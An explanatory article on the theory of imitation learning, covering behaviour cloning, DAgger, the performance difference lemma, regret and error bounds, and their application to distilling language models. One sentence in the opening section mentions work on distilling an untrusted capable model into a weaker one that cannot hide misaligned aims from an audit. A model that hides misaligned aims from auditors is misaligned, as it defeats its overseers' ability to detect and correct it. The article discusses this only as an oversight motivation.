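# Copying a stronger policy with a weaker learner: what interactive imitation theory guarantees

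## Teacher, student and what a guarantee compares

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one decision-making system, the student, learns to behave like another, the teacher, from examples of what the teacher does. Many papers call them the learner and the expert. The teacher may be a person, a planning program or a larger neural network. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project. Its neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

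Developers often copy a strong system into a weaker one to save money. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that smaller models cost less to run, are easier to update and can run locally. A weaker system may also be easier to inspect and oversee. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) explores copying a model too capable to trust into one that overseers judge too weak to hide misaligned aims from an audit.

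A guarantee for such a student is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, bounds how much worse the student can perform than the teacher.

### States, actions and returns

For a car that has to stay in its lane, a state describes the situation at the moment of a decision, such as the car's position on the road. An action is something the car can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one drive from start to finish, and the horizon H is the number of decisions in it. After each action, the car receives a reward and moves to a next state, which depends on the current state, the action and possibly chance. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. The return J of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode.

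Suppose the road has only two states, centre and shoulder, and H = 10. The car starts in the centre and earns 1 for each decision it makes there and 0 for each decision on the shoulder. In the centre it can hold its lane or drift onto the shoulder. On the shoulder it can steer back or stay there. The teacher holds its lane in the centre and steers back from the shoulder, so it never leaves the centre and its return is 10.

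The value V_h(s) is the reward that a policy can expect from decision h onward, starting in state s. The action value Q_h(s, a) is the expected reward if the car first takes action a and then follows the policy. For the teacher at the first decision, V is 10 in the centre. Q for drifting is 9, because the car earns 1 for the first decision, nothing for the second while the teacher steers back, and 8 for the rest. A single drift therefore reduces the total reward by 1, provided that the teacher steers from then on.

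Finally, each policy has its own distribution of states, which is the probability of finding the car in each state at decision h if that policy has made all the earlier decisions. Under the teacher's policy, the car is always in the centre.

The student normally sees none of the rewards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set up the problem this way in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The student copies the teacher's behaviour, and the theorem compares their returns on a reward the student hasn't seen. They also stress that the teacher can be any policy, optimal or not, so a student that matches a poor driver within a small margin satisfies the guarantee.

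### Inputs that depend on the student

Imitation resembles ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples. The states are the inputs and the teacher's actions are the labels. The difference is that an imitator's actions affect its later inputs. If it lets a car drift, it changes the next state it sees, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

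Most statistical learning theory assumes that training and test inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In imitation learning, a student's own policy affects which inputs it sees, so one mistake can take it into situations that look nothing like the training examples, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) centres its analysis on this difference from supervised learning, which is the main one shaping the theory. Osa and colleagues list others, including that examples are costly to gather and that a robot's body may be unable to do what a human body did.

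The source of the training states also matters. With demonstrations, the teacher acts and the student learns from the recording. Training only on such recordings is called behaviour cloning. With interactive labels, the student acts and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there. The standard algorithm for this is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Thinking Machines Lab compares learning from demonstrations to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but whose positions a novice will rarely reach. A coach who comments on the novice's own games discusses weaker positions, but they are more useful because the novice actually reaches them.

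In the formal setup of *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), the student picks a policy, runs it for an episode, and may ask for the teacher's action at any state along the way. The answer doesn't show how good the alternatives are, so the student cannot tell from one label whether its own choice would have been harmless or disastrous.

### The performance difference lemma

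How much does the student lose, then, by acting differently from the teacher? There is an exact answer, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less. For a fixed horizon (a case that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves to students as an exercise) it reads:

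J(teacher) − J(student) = sum over h = 1, …, H of the average of [ V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a) ]

V and Q are the teacher's value functions. The average is over the states s that the student visits at decision h and the actions a it takes there. The formula adds up the loss from each of the student's actions, assuming the teacher takes over afterwards.

Ross and colleagues give a simple proof. It considers a series of drives in which the student makes the first few decisions and the teacher makes the rest. The return is the teacher's if the handover comes before the first decision, and the student's if it never comes. Delaying the handover by one decision changes the return by exactly what the student's action at that decision loses compared with the teacher's, averaged over the states the student has reached. These H changes add up to the gap between the two policies' returns.

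Suppose two students drive on the toy road. In the centre, each drifts with probability 0.1 and otherwise holds its lane. On the shoulder, student A carries on along the shoulder because none of its training examples came from there, while student B has learned to steer back.

| | Student A (stays on the shoulder) | Student B (steers back) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the teacher on the teacher's own route | 10% | 10% |
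| Loss from actions in the centre | 0.613 | 0.826 |
| Loss from actions on the shoulder | 2.874 | 0 |
| Return gap (total loss) | 3.487 | 0.826 |
| Return | 6.513 | 9.174 |

A test on fresh demonstrations cannot distinguish student A from student B, because the teacher is always in the centre, where both students disagree with it one time in ten. But A's return gap is more than four times B's, and over four fifths of A's gap comes from a place the teacher never visits. A guarantee about the student's return must therefore take into account the states that the student itself visits.

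The lemma holds for any two policies, so the teacher and student can swap roles. The average is then over the teacher's states, which demonstrations supply, but the loss from each wrong action is measured with the *student* continuing afterwards, which demonstrations don't show. For student A, a drift at the first decision now adds 6.1 to the loss instead of 1, because A never gets back. The total is still 3.487.

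Under the lemma, disagreeing with the teacher does not reduce the student's return where the two actions are equally good. A student that overtakes on a different but equally safe stretch of road, for example, loses no return. A term can also be negative, because the student can choose a better action than an imperfect teacher does. The lemma is an identity, so it holds however the student was trained and whether or not it could ever match the teacher. It is hard to use in practice because the student does not have access to the teacher's Q. A usable guarantee has to replace the bracket with something measurable, such as how often the two disagree, together with a limit on how much one disagreement can reduce the return.

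### Where the gap comes from

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between teacher and student to three kinds of error. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best available setting of the student, for instance because the search gets stuck. Finite-sample error arises because the teacher has supplied a limited number of examples. Misspecification error arises when no setting of the student reproduces the teacher.

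Any of the three errors could explain a 10% drift rate. The developers may have stopped training too early (optimisation error), the recordings may contain too few bends (finite-sample error), or the student's camera may be too coarse to show a gentle bend (misspecification error). More data reduces finite-sample error, and a better search or more computation reduces optimisation error. Neither remedy reduces misspecification error, which depends only on the teacher and on the policy class Π, the set of policies that the student's architecture and inputs allow. The developer has to change one of those two, for example by fitting a better camera or choosing a teacher that drives in a way the student can copy.

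Suppose the coarse camera makes the 10% drift unavoidable. Student B is then the best policy in the class, and its gap of 0.826 is misspecification error. Student A loses a further 2.661, which is avoidable, but avoiding it requires data from the states where the student needs it. More recordings of this teacher would not help, because they would never show the shoulder.

Theorems for students that cannot match their teacher usually have two terms that follow this division. The one in Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, has the form

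error of the student ≤ C_apx × (error of the best student in Π) + C_est × log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here "error" measures how far the student's probability distribution over episodes is from the teacher's. The number of episodes is n, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C_apx (the approximation ratio) and C_est are multipliers that depend on the algorithm and the setting. The guarantee has no term for optimisation error because the theorem assumes that the algorithm completes its search.

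With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 16.8. If C_apx = 3, C_est = 1 and the best-in-class error is 0.02 (values invented for illustration), a thousand episodes give a bound of 0.06 + 0.0168, or about 0.077, and a hundred thousand give about 0.0602. More data barely lowers the bound after that, because it can't fall below 0.06, three times the best student's error. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, divide the error the same way and note that no algorithm that must return a member of Π can do better than the best-in-class error.

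This floor vanishes under realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues assume it for most of their results, and much of the older theory relies on it too. It is demanding because the student must be able to copy the teacher in every state, and a weaker student can violate it in at least three ways.

- **Too few parameters.** The teacher's policy may be too complicated for a smaller network. Viano and colleagues tested this regime with a teacher network 64 units wide and students that were progressively narrower. Size alone does not settle the matter, though, because a large network can follow a simple rule that a small one copies perfectly.
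- **Missing information.** A human driver can read a police officer's hand signals at a junction. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give this as a case where a self-driving car may not perceive what its teacher acted on, and no amount of capacity makes up for an input that never arrives.
- **Missing actions.** A humanoid robot cannot make every movement that a person makes. Even two robots of the same model differ, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note, because manufacturing flaws and wear change the lengths of their limbs and how they respond.

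### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model fits the same definitions. It writes a response one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. As Rohatgi and colleagues explain, the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end, so the environment adds no randomness. The horizon is the length of the response in tokens, which can run to thousands. The return might be 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

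Under that reward, V is the teacher's chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. If the teacher would succeed 90% of the time from some point, but only 60% of the time after the student's next token, that token lowers V by 0.3. The student's own text also determines what it reads next, just as steering determines what the car encounters next. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a wrong intermediate step. Once the student has written one, the teacher's original solution no longer describes how to continue. The student can add a correction, but it cannot return to the earlier state as the car can, because the tokens it has written remain in the text.

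All three failures of realizability can also occur in text generation. A small model may lack the capacity to represent a large one's probabilities. The teacher may be given a worked solution that the student won't have in use. A teacher with a calculator or a search engine can take actions that a student without those tools cannot. Song and Zheng point out that when a model uses tools, the state has to include the tools' outputs and the model's memory, so the model's own words alone no longer determine the next state.

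## Running DAgger and reading its bound

Behaviour cloning trains a student only on the teacher's recordings. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a small fraction ε of the teacher's states, its return over H steps can be up to H²ε lower than the teacher's, assuming each reward lies between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves this bound. DAgger replaces one factor of H with a number that is often much smaller, but it must query the teacher during training.

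### The quadratic bound for cloning

Take a teacher that always chooses the same action in the same state. Let the student and the teacher start from the same place, and let chance events fall the same way for both. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so the student has lost nothing. The first disagreement comes at decision h with probability at most ε_h, the student's error rate on the states the teacher visits at that decision. From then on H − h + 1 rewards remain. At worst the teacher would have collected all of them and the student collects none, which gives

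J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ sum over h of ε_h × (H − h + 1) ≤ H²ε

where ε is the average of the ε_h. If the error rate is the same at every decision, the sum comes to about half of H²ε. Lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, count only the rewards after the mistake and get εH(H − 1)/2. For the two-state road, with ten decisions and a 10% drift rate, that is 4.5. Student A, which stays on the shoulder, loses 3.487, and student B, which steers back, loses 0.826. The bound is the same for both because it allows for a student that never recovers.

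No bound that uses only ε and H can improve on H²ε by more than a constant factor. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* gives an example with three states. The teacher moves from the start state to a safe state and stays there. A wrong first action leads to a trap, where the student has never seen the right action and loses 1 at every decision. The teacher makes only one of its H decisions in the start state, so a student can err there with probability Hε and still have an average error of ε. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the student enters the trap one time in ten and then loses about 1,000, so its average loss is about 100, or H²ε.

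Errors can also build up without a trap. Matti Kääriäinen found a case in 2006 in which a program labels a sequence of items with 0 or 1 and uses its previous label to predict the next. One wrong label can turn all the later ones wrong, until a second error happens to flip them back. A reply below the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* gives the exact number of wrong labels to expect:

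H/2 − [(1 − 2ε) − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)] / 4ε

For short sequences, the formula gives roughly εH²/2 wrong labels. With ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 wrong labels out of 100 and 284 out of 1,000, whereas independent errors would give 0.1 and 1. The growth then slows because errors increasingly cancel, and the total approaches half the labels.

The analysis so far counts disagreements, so it assumes that a student can match the teacher's action exactly. But a steering angle is continuous, and a learned angle is always slightly off. *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) cites recent work showing that errors can then compound exponentially, even in benign settings, if the student learns only from the teacher's data. The blog post with the three-state example explains why, using two systems that produce identical demonstrations. The teacher keeps each system exactly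 on a line. Off the line, the two systems need opposite corrections, but the demonstrations don't show which system needs which. A smooth student has to commit to one kind of correction, and on the wrong system each correction increases the drift, which leads to a larger wrong correction.

### Error on the student's own states

The performance difference lemma suggests a better quantity to control, the student's error rate on the states it visits itself. An action that agrees with the teacher's loses nothing. One that disagrees loses at most u, the recoverability constant, which is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a fraction ε_own of the states in its own episodes, then

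J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ u × H × ε_own

On the two-state road, u is 1 because a single drift adds 1 to the loss. Student A disagrees with the teacher at 41% of the states it visits, and student B at 9.2%. The bounds are 4.14 for A and 0.917 for B, close to their true losses.

Duisterhof and colleagues illustrate u by comparing a wrong step on a wide, flat field, which loses little reward, with the same step on a narrow mountain ridge, which can lose all the reward that remained. In the worst case u is as large as H, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small if, after another policy's mistake, the teacher returns within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in anyway. If the return counts agreements with the teacher, u is at most 1.

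Because u is a worst case over all the states the student can reach, a long drive with one deadly junction has about the same u as a drive along a cliff. It also depends on the teacher's ability to recover, not the student's. If the student is too weak to carry out the recovery, as Student A is, u stays the same but ε_own is larger, because the student disagrees with the teacher wherever a recovery is needed.

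To make ε_own small, the student has to train on its own states, but those states depend on the policy that training produces. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each decision. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this for driving. The first policy learns the opening decision from ordinary recordings. It then makes that decision itself and hands control to the teacher, whose next action becomes training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will later meet, and the loss is at most uHε. But an episode of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another. A second method, SMILe, gradually replaced the teacher with a random mixture of learned policies, some worse than others.

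### The algorithm

DAgger produces a single policy that serves for every decision. In the version of Ross and colleagues it runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any student policy.
2. In round i, let the teacher act with probability β_i at each decision, and let the current student act otherwise.
3. Run this combination for some episodes and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would take at each recorded state.
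5. Add these pairs of states and actions to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next student on the whole dataset.
7. After N rounds, return the student that does best in validation.

In step 4 the teacher's answer goes into the dataset and has no effect on the episode. If the student steers towards the ditch, the car goes that way, and the dataset gains the teacher's answer for that situation. Step 5 keeps the old examples so that later students don't forget how to handle earlier situations.

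The mixing in step 2 is optional. Normally β_1 = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. The simplest version then sets β to zero. Another reduces it gradually, for example by half each round, because early students make many mistakes and may visit states that no later student will see. Even a small β matters over a long episode. In round 10 of the halving schedule, the teacher makes only about 0.2% of the decisions, but it has an 86% chance of acting at least once in an episode of 1,000 decisions. By round 20, that chance is about 0.2%.

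Validation in step 7 should use fresh episodes from each student, since the theorem concerns each student's error on the states it visits. A student picked at random from the N also has a guarantee, on average. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) note in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* that the last student has no such guarantee, though Bagnell observes that it is often good enough in practice.

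### Why low regret is enough

The proof treats training as a game of N rounds. In round i the algorithm chooses a policy π_i, and the states π_i visits determine a loss function L_i. For any policy π, L_i(π) is π's average loss at those states. The loss must be at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the teacher. The algorithm incurs L_i(π_i), but L_i can also be computed for policies that never ran, because the teacher's answers at those states were recorded.

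The best single policy in hindsight has an average loss of

ε_N = minimum over π in Π of (1/N) × [L_1(π) + … + L_N(π)]

The average regret γ_N is the algorithm's average loss over the N rounds, minus ε_N. An algorithm is no-regret if γ_N goes to zero or below as N grows, whatever the losses in each round. Retraining on all the data so far is called Follow-the-Leader, because it always uses the policy that would have done best up to now. It is no-regret if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in the policy's parameters at least as much as some fixed parabola. Duisterhof and colleagues give the intuition that each new batch becomes a vanishing fraction of the dataset, so the policy should eventually settle.

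Leaving out the mixing, the reduction takes four steps.

1. By the definition of regret, the students' average loss on their own states is ε_N + γ_N.
2. The smallest of N numbers is no larger than their average, so at least one student has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.
3. By the performance difference lemma, that student's return is at most uH(ε_N + γ_N) below the teacher's.
4. Once N is of order uH, up to logarithmic factors, uHγ_N is no larger than a constant.

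Therefore some student in the sequence satisfies

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ uHε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with H. To take three invented rounds, suppose the students' losses on their own states are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, and the best policy in hindsight averages 0.05. The students average 0.16, so the regret is 0.11, and the theorem promises a student with a loss of 0.16 or less. The third does better than that.

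Step 4 takes more work than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues give the regret rate as (ln N + 1)/N times a constant that depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. If that constant is 1, with u = 2 and H = 1,000, the regret term uHγ_N is about 400 after 20 rounds, 16 after 1,000 and 2 after 10,000. Mixing adds a further penalty. Ross and colleagues give this as 2/N times the largest possible loss, multiplied by about 12 if β halves each round and by about 76 if β falls by a tenth each round.

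These figures also assume that each round's loss is measured perfectly. Using finitely many episodes introduces sampling error. If the loss is at most 1, the general formula gives about 24 million episodes as the number required to bring that error's contribution to the bound down to 1 with 95% confidence. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the growth of this requirement from H² to roughly H.

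Requiring strong convexity also limits which learners the guarantee covers. Bagnell writes that formal results exist only for learners such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, although DAgger often works well with others. If the student is a deep neural network, low regret is an extra assumption.

### What ε_N means for a weak student

If the policy class contains the teacher's policy and the loss is the rate of disagreement with the teacher, ε_N is zero, because the teacher's policy is among the candidates in hindsight and makes no errors. For a weaker student, ε_N may stay above zero. For example, if a network is too small to agree with the teacher on more than 95% of the states in the training run, its ε_N is at least 0.05, and running more rounds reduces only γ_N.

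According to Bagnell, the guarantee is that either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard for the student, or some policy in the sequence imitates the teacher well. The theorem doesn't rule out the first outcome, which is a real possibility for a weak student.

The value of ε_N also depends on the run, because it averages over the states that all N students visited, including early students that drove badly. If most of the first ten rounds out of a hundred end in ditches, the best policy in hindsight has to imitate the teacher in ditches too, and a small network may lose accuracy on the road as a result. A run with better early students could have a lower ε_N for the same policy class and teacher. Cheng and colleagues define a constant that doesn't depend on the run by taking the worst sequence of policies the class allows. This constant is at least as large as the ε_N of any run.

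Finally, the bound compares the student with the teacher, not with the best policy in the student's class. Suppose ε_N is 0.05 and the bound allows a loss of 100 relative to the teacher. The class may also contain a policy that disagrees with the teacher 8% of the time but loses nothing by it. DAgger would still favour the policy with fewer disagreements, even if each one causes a large loss, and its student could end up 100 below the best policy available. Results that compare a student with the best policy in its class come later, as do methods for a teacher whose labels are wrong.

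### The bounds with numbers

Take H = 1,000 and rewards between 0 and 1. No student can lose more than 1,000, so a bound of 1,000 is empty.

| Method | Error | u | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | ε = 0.001 | not used | 1,000 (empty) |
| Cloning | ε = 0.00001 | not used | 10 |
| DAgger | ε_N = 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| DAgger | ε_N = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 (empty) |
| DAgger | ε_N = 0.05 | 2 | 100 |
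| DAgger | ε_N = 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 (empty) |

The DAgger rows leave out the O(1) term. The cloning bound is informative only if ε is below 1/H, which here means fewer than one error in a thousand decisions. The DAgger bound is informative only if ε_N is below 1/u. A student whose limited capacity keeps its error at 5% or above can therefore have a useful guarantee only on tasks forgiving enough that u is below 20.

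The two errors are not directly comparable, because cloning's ε is measured on the teacher's states and ε_N on all the states the students encountered. A student that reaches 0.001 on the teacher's states may do much worse on the students' states, so the step from 1,000 to 2 in the table overstates what a weak student would gain. Log-loss training changes the cloning side of this comparison, as the next section explains.

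### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, with students that were small even then.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. The student was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the person's laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell puts the cloned student's rate at three to four falls per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, whereas DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. A linear formula was evidently good enough for this track once it had the right examples, so the floor for this student must have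 been low.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The student saw only features of the last four images and its own recent actions, and it used four linear classifiers, one per button, so it had both less information and less capacity than the teacher. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 examples. The score was the distance Mario travelled on random stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 with no mixing after the first round and 3,030 with β halving each round. When β fell by only a tenth each round, DAgger learned more slowly and was still improving at the end, which fits the larger mixing penalty. Cloning stopped improving at a lower score. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching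 them and never demonstrated how to get free.

The Mario policy trained with DAgger covered about 70% of an average stage. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable because the learner lacked information, but the experiment doesn't show how much is due to that rather than to too few rounds or a poor fit.

The handwriting task used about 6,600 words (52,000 characters), with nine tenths for training and one tenth for testing. A classifier read each word from left to right, using its previous guess as an input. Reading each character on its own gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous character gave 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own guesses, gave 85.5%. The small gain is expected because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input.

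Bagnell also reports a later test in which a drone learned from a human pilot to fly between trees and did nearly as well as the pilot. Many of its crashes happened because it dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. The student had no memory, so no number of corrections could have taught it to act on a tree it no longer saw. Bagnell suggested adding memory, which changes the policy class.

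### What later analyses changed

Cheng and colleagues developed algorithms that can converge in fewer rounds than DAgger. DAgger's analysis treats each round's loss as if an opponent might have chosen it, although the environment and the teacher stay the same. Their algorithms learn a model that predicts how the next loss will respond to a change of policy. If the model class contains the true model, regret can fall in proportion to 1/N² instead of (ln N)/N. Their bound still includes the policy class's error floor, so a weak student reaches that floor sooner, but the floor is no lower.

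A more basic problem is that the bound uses the rate of disagreement with the teacher, which isn't convex because it jumps as the policy's parameters change. DAgger therefore trains on a smooth substitute such as the squared hinge loss. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, point out that when the policy class does not contain the teacher, minimising the substitute can produce a very different policy from minimising actual disagreements. For a weak student, ε_N may then be large when measured by the substitute loss, even if some policy in the class rarely disagrees with the teacher.

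Working with disagreements directly has another problem. Li and Zhang prove that an algorithm restricted to playing policies from the original class cannot guarantee vanishing regret in general. Suppose, for example, that the class has two policies for a route with a fork. One always takes the road into town, where it errs 40% of the time, but would copy the teacher perfectly on the motorway. The other always takes the motorway, where it errs 40% of the time, but would be perfect in town. Leaving aside the decision at the fork, whichever policy runs has an error of 0.4, while the other would have had none on the same states. Over all rounds, at least one of the two would therefore have averaged 0.2 or less, so the regret is at least 0.2 however long the run is.

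Li and Zhang avoid this problem by letting the student randomise, drawing each action from a weighted mixture of the policies in the class. An even mixture at the fork takes each road half the time and errs on 20% of the states instead of 40%. The loss is linear in the weights, so standard no-regret algorithms apply. One of their two algorithms needs on the order of 1/x² rounds to reach an average regret of x. The other needs about 1/x rounds, and both need the same order of labels. For a regret of 0.01, the first takes roughly 10,000 rounds and the second 100, ignoring constants. Both assume a subroutine that finds the best policy in the class for any set of labelled examples.

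The regret used so far is static, meaning it compares the whole run with one fixed policy. Dynamic regret is a stricter standard that compares each round with the best policy for that round's states. This can lower the floor, because no single policy has to suit the states of every student in the run, but it can raise the regret by the same amount. If the two policies at the fork take turns, their error of 0.4 consists of a floor of 0.2 and a regret of 0.2 under the static standard, and a floor of zero and a regret of 0.4 under the dynamic one. Li and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm in their framework can guarantee that average dynamic regret goes to zero.

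## Choosing between demonstrations and interactive labels

The H²ε bound on cloning's error grows quadratically with task length, and for years it was the main theoretical argument for DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that much of this growth comes from counting errors one decision at a time. If the policy class contains the teacher's policy, cloning with a suitable loss is as good in the worst case as any interactive method, at least when the student uses the same parameters at every decision and teacher data is counted in episodes. If either of these last two conditions fails, interaction can require much less teacher data.

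### Comparing whole episodes

An episode, written out in full, is a list of states and actions. Each policy makes some lists more likely than others, so one way to compare a student with its teacher is to measure how far apart their probabilities for whole episodes are. Let P_T(o) be the probability of episode o under the teacher and P_S(o) its probability under the student. Two standard distances are

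total variation = ½ × sum over o of |P_T(o) − P_S(o)|

squared Hellinger distance = sum over o of (√P_T(o) − √P_S(o))²

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event, such as "the car leaves its lane at least once". It ranges from 0 to 1. The squared Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 2, and is at least the square of the total variation and at most twice the total variation.

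On the two-state road with ten decisions, the teacher holds its lane all ten times in every episode. A student that drifts with probability 0.1 at each decision in the lane produces the same episode with probability 0.9^10, or 0.349. The total variation between the teacher's and student's episode distributions is therefore 0.651, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.819. Student A, which stays on the shoulder, and student B, which steers back, have the same values because they behave identically until the first drift.

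If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, the largest possible gap in return between teacher and student is exactly R times the total variation distance between their distributions over episodes. The student never sees the rewards, so a guarantee has to hold for every reward function in this range. The gap is largest when the total reward is R for every episode the teacher produces more often than the student does, and 0 for the rest.

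Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this equality requires the state to record the history, because a reward can depend only on the current state and action. Text meets this condition, so a reward given at the last token can depend on the whole response. When the car is in the centre of the road, its state doesn't show whether it drifted earlier. This rules out some rewards, so R times the total variation is only an upper limit. With R = 10, that limit is 6.51, well above what either student loses under the reward used earlier.

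### The guarantee for log-loss cloning

The logarithmic loss on a recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the student gives to that action. It is 0 if p = 1, about 0.1 if p = 0.9 and 4.6 if p = 0.01. Summed over an episode, the loss is higher when the teacher's whole sequence of actions is less probable under the student's policy. Minimising it therefore picks the policy in Π that makes the recorded episodes most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood estimation show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between student and teacher after training on n episodes is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

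For a deterministic teacher, meaning one that always chooses the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues turn this into a bound on the return:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear in the bound. If R = 1, the log term is 50 and n = 4,000, the student's expected reward is at most 0.1 below the teacher's. (With δ = 0.05, a log term of 50 allows for about 10^20 policies.) If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the student's success rate is at most ten percentage points below the teacher's. This limit is the same whether an answer takes 100 decisions or 10,000, provided that a policy class of the same size still contains the teacher.

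If every decision can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. With H = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is 100. The older analysis has an extra factor of H, which puts its bound far above 1,000. That bound is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 1,000.

The proof counts an episode as wrong if the student disagrees with the teacher anywhere in it.

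1. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other episode loses at most R. The return gap is therefore at most R times the probability of a wrong episode.
2. This probability is the same whether the teacher or the student is acting. Until the first disagreement, the two behave identically and reach the same states with the same probabilities.
3. For a deterministic teacher, the probability of a wrong episode is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.
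4. Log-loss training keeps that distance small.

The second step achieves what DAgger achieves by collecting new labels. Student A's error rate per decision is much higher on the states it visits than on those the teacher visits, but it gets 65.1% of episodes wrong in both cases.

Counting whole episodes also removes some of the looseness in the older bound, H²ε, where ε is the error rate per decision. Suppose two students each make mistakes in one episode out of a hundred, with H = 1,000 decisions per episode and a reward of up to 1 per decision. One makes a single mistake in each bad episode, and the other errs at all 1,000 decisions. Their error rates per decision are 0.00001 and 0.01, so the older bound is 10 for the first and 10,000 for the second. But neither can lose more than 1,000 in a bad episode, so each loses at most 10 per episode on average.

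Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound without the logarithmic loss, for a student that minimises its number of errors, if the class holds only deterministic policies and the student fits every recorded action. If training leaves some recorded actions wrong, that bound depends on the horizon. The log-loss version is less sensitive to imperfect training and also works for teachers that randomise.

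### Why asking the teacher does not improve the worst case

Foster and colleagues prove that an interactive method can't do better in general. For any n and H, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n on average. This includes algorithms that choose their own actions and receive the teacher's label at every state. The bound holds even though the problem is forgiving, with a recoverability constant u of only 1.

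Suppose each drive has a 1/n chance of being foggy from start to finish, and the two possible teachers act differently only in fog. There is about a 37% chance that none of n training drives is foggy. In that case the student has to guess which teacher it is copying, and for at least one of the two, it guesses wrong at least half the time. A wrong guess adds a loss of H on every foggy drive, so the average loss is at least about 0.18 × H/n. Labels from the teacher don't help, because the student's actions can't bring on fog.

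The classical comparison between cloning and DAgger was misleading in this respect, because the quadratic bound describes what can happen to a cloned student with a given error rate per decision, not how much data the best offline method needs.

### Teachers that randomise

A teacher may choose its actions at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens. The proof above then fails, because even a perfect copy would often pick a different action from the teacher. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound becomes

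√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R × log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here σ² measures how much the teacher's random choices matter. It is the average of (V − Q)² under the teacher's policy, summed over decisions. It is zero for a deterministic teacher and for one that tosses a coin between two equally good routes. It is never more than R².

When σ² is above zero, the first term eventually dominates, and it shrinks only as 1/√n. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many episodes, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic teacher. Foster and colleagues show that, in general, interaction cannot avoid this slower rate. To see why, suppose two candidate teachers turn left at a junction 50% and 51% of the time. Telling them apart takes thousands of observations, whether the teacher or the learner drives the car to the junction.

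With rewards at every decision, σ² can be as large as H², and a useful guarantee then requires on the order of H² episodes. If the task is forgiving enough that no single action changes the expected return by more than 2 in either direction, σ² is at most 4H. For H = 1,000, that is 4,000 instead of a possible million.

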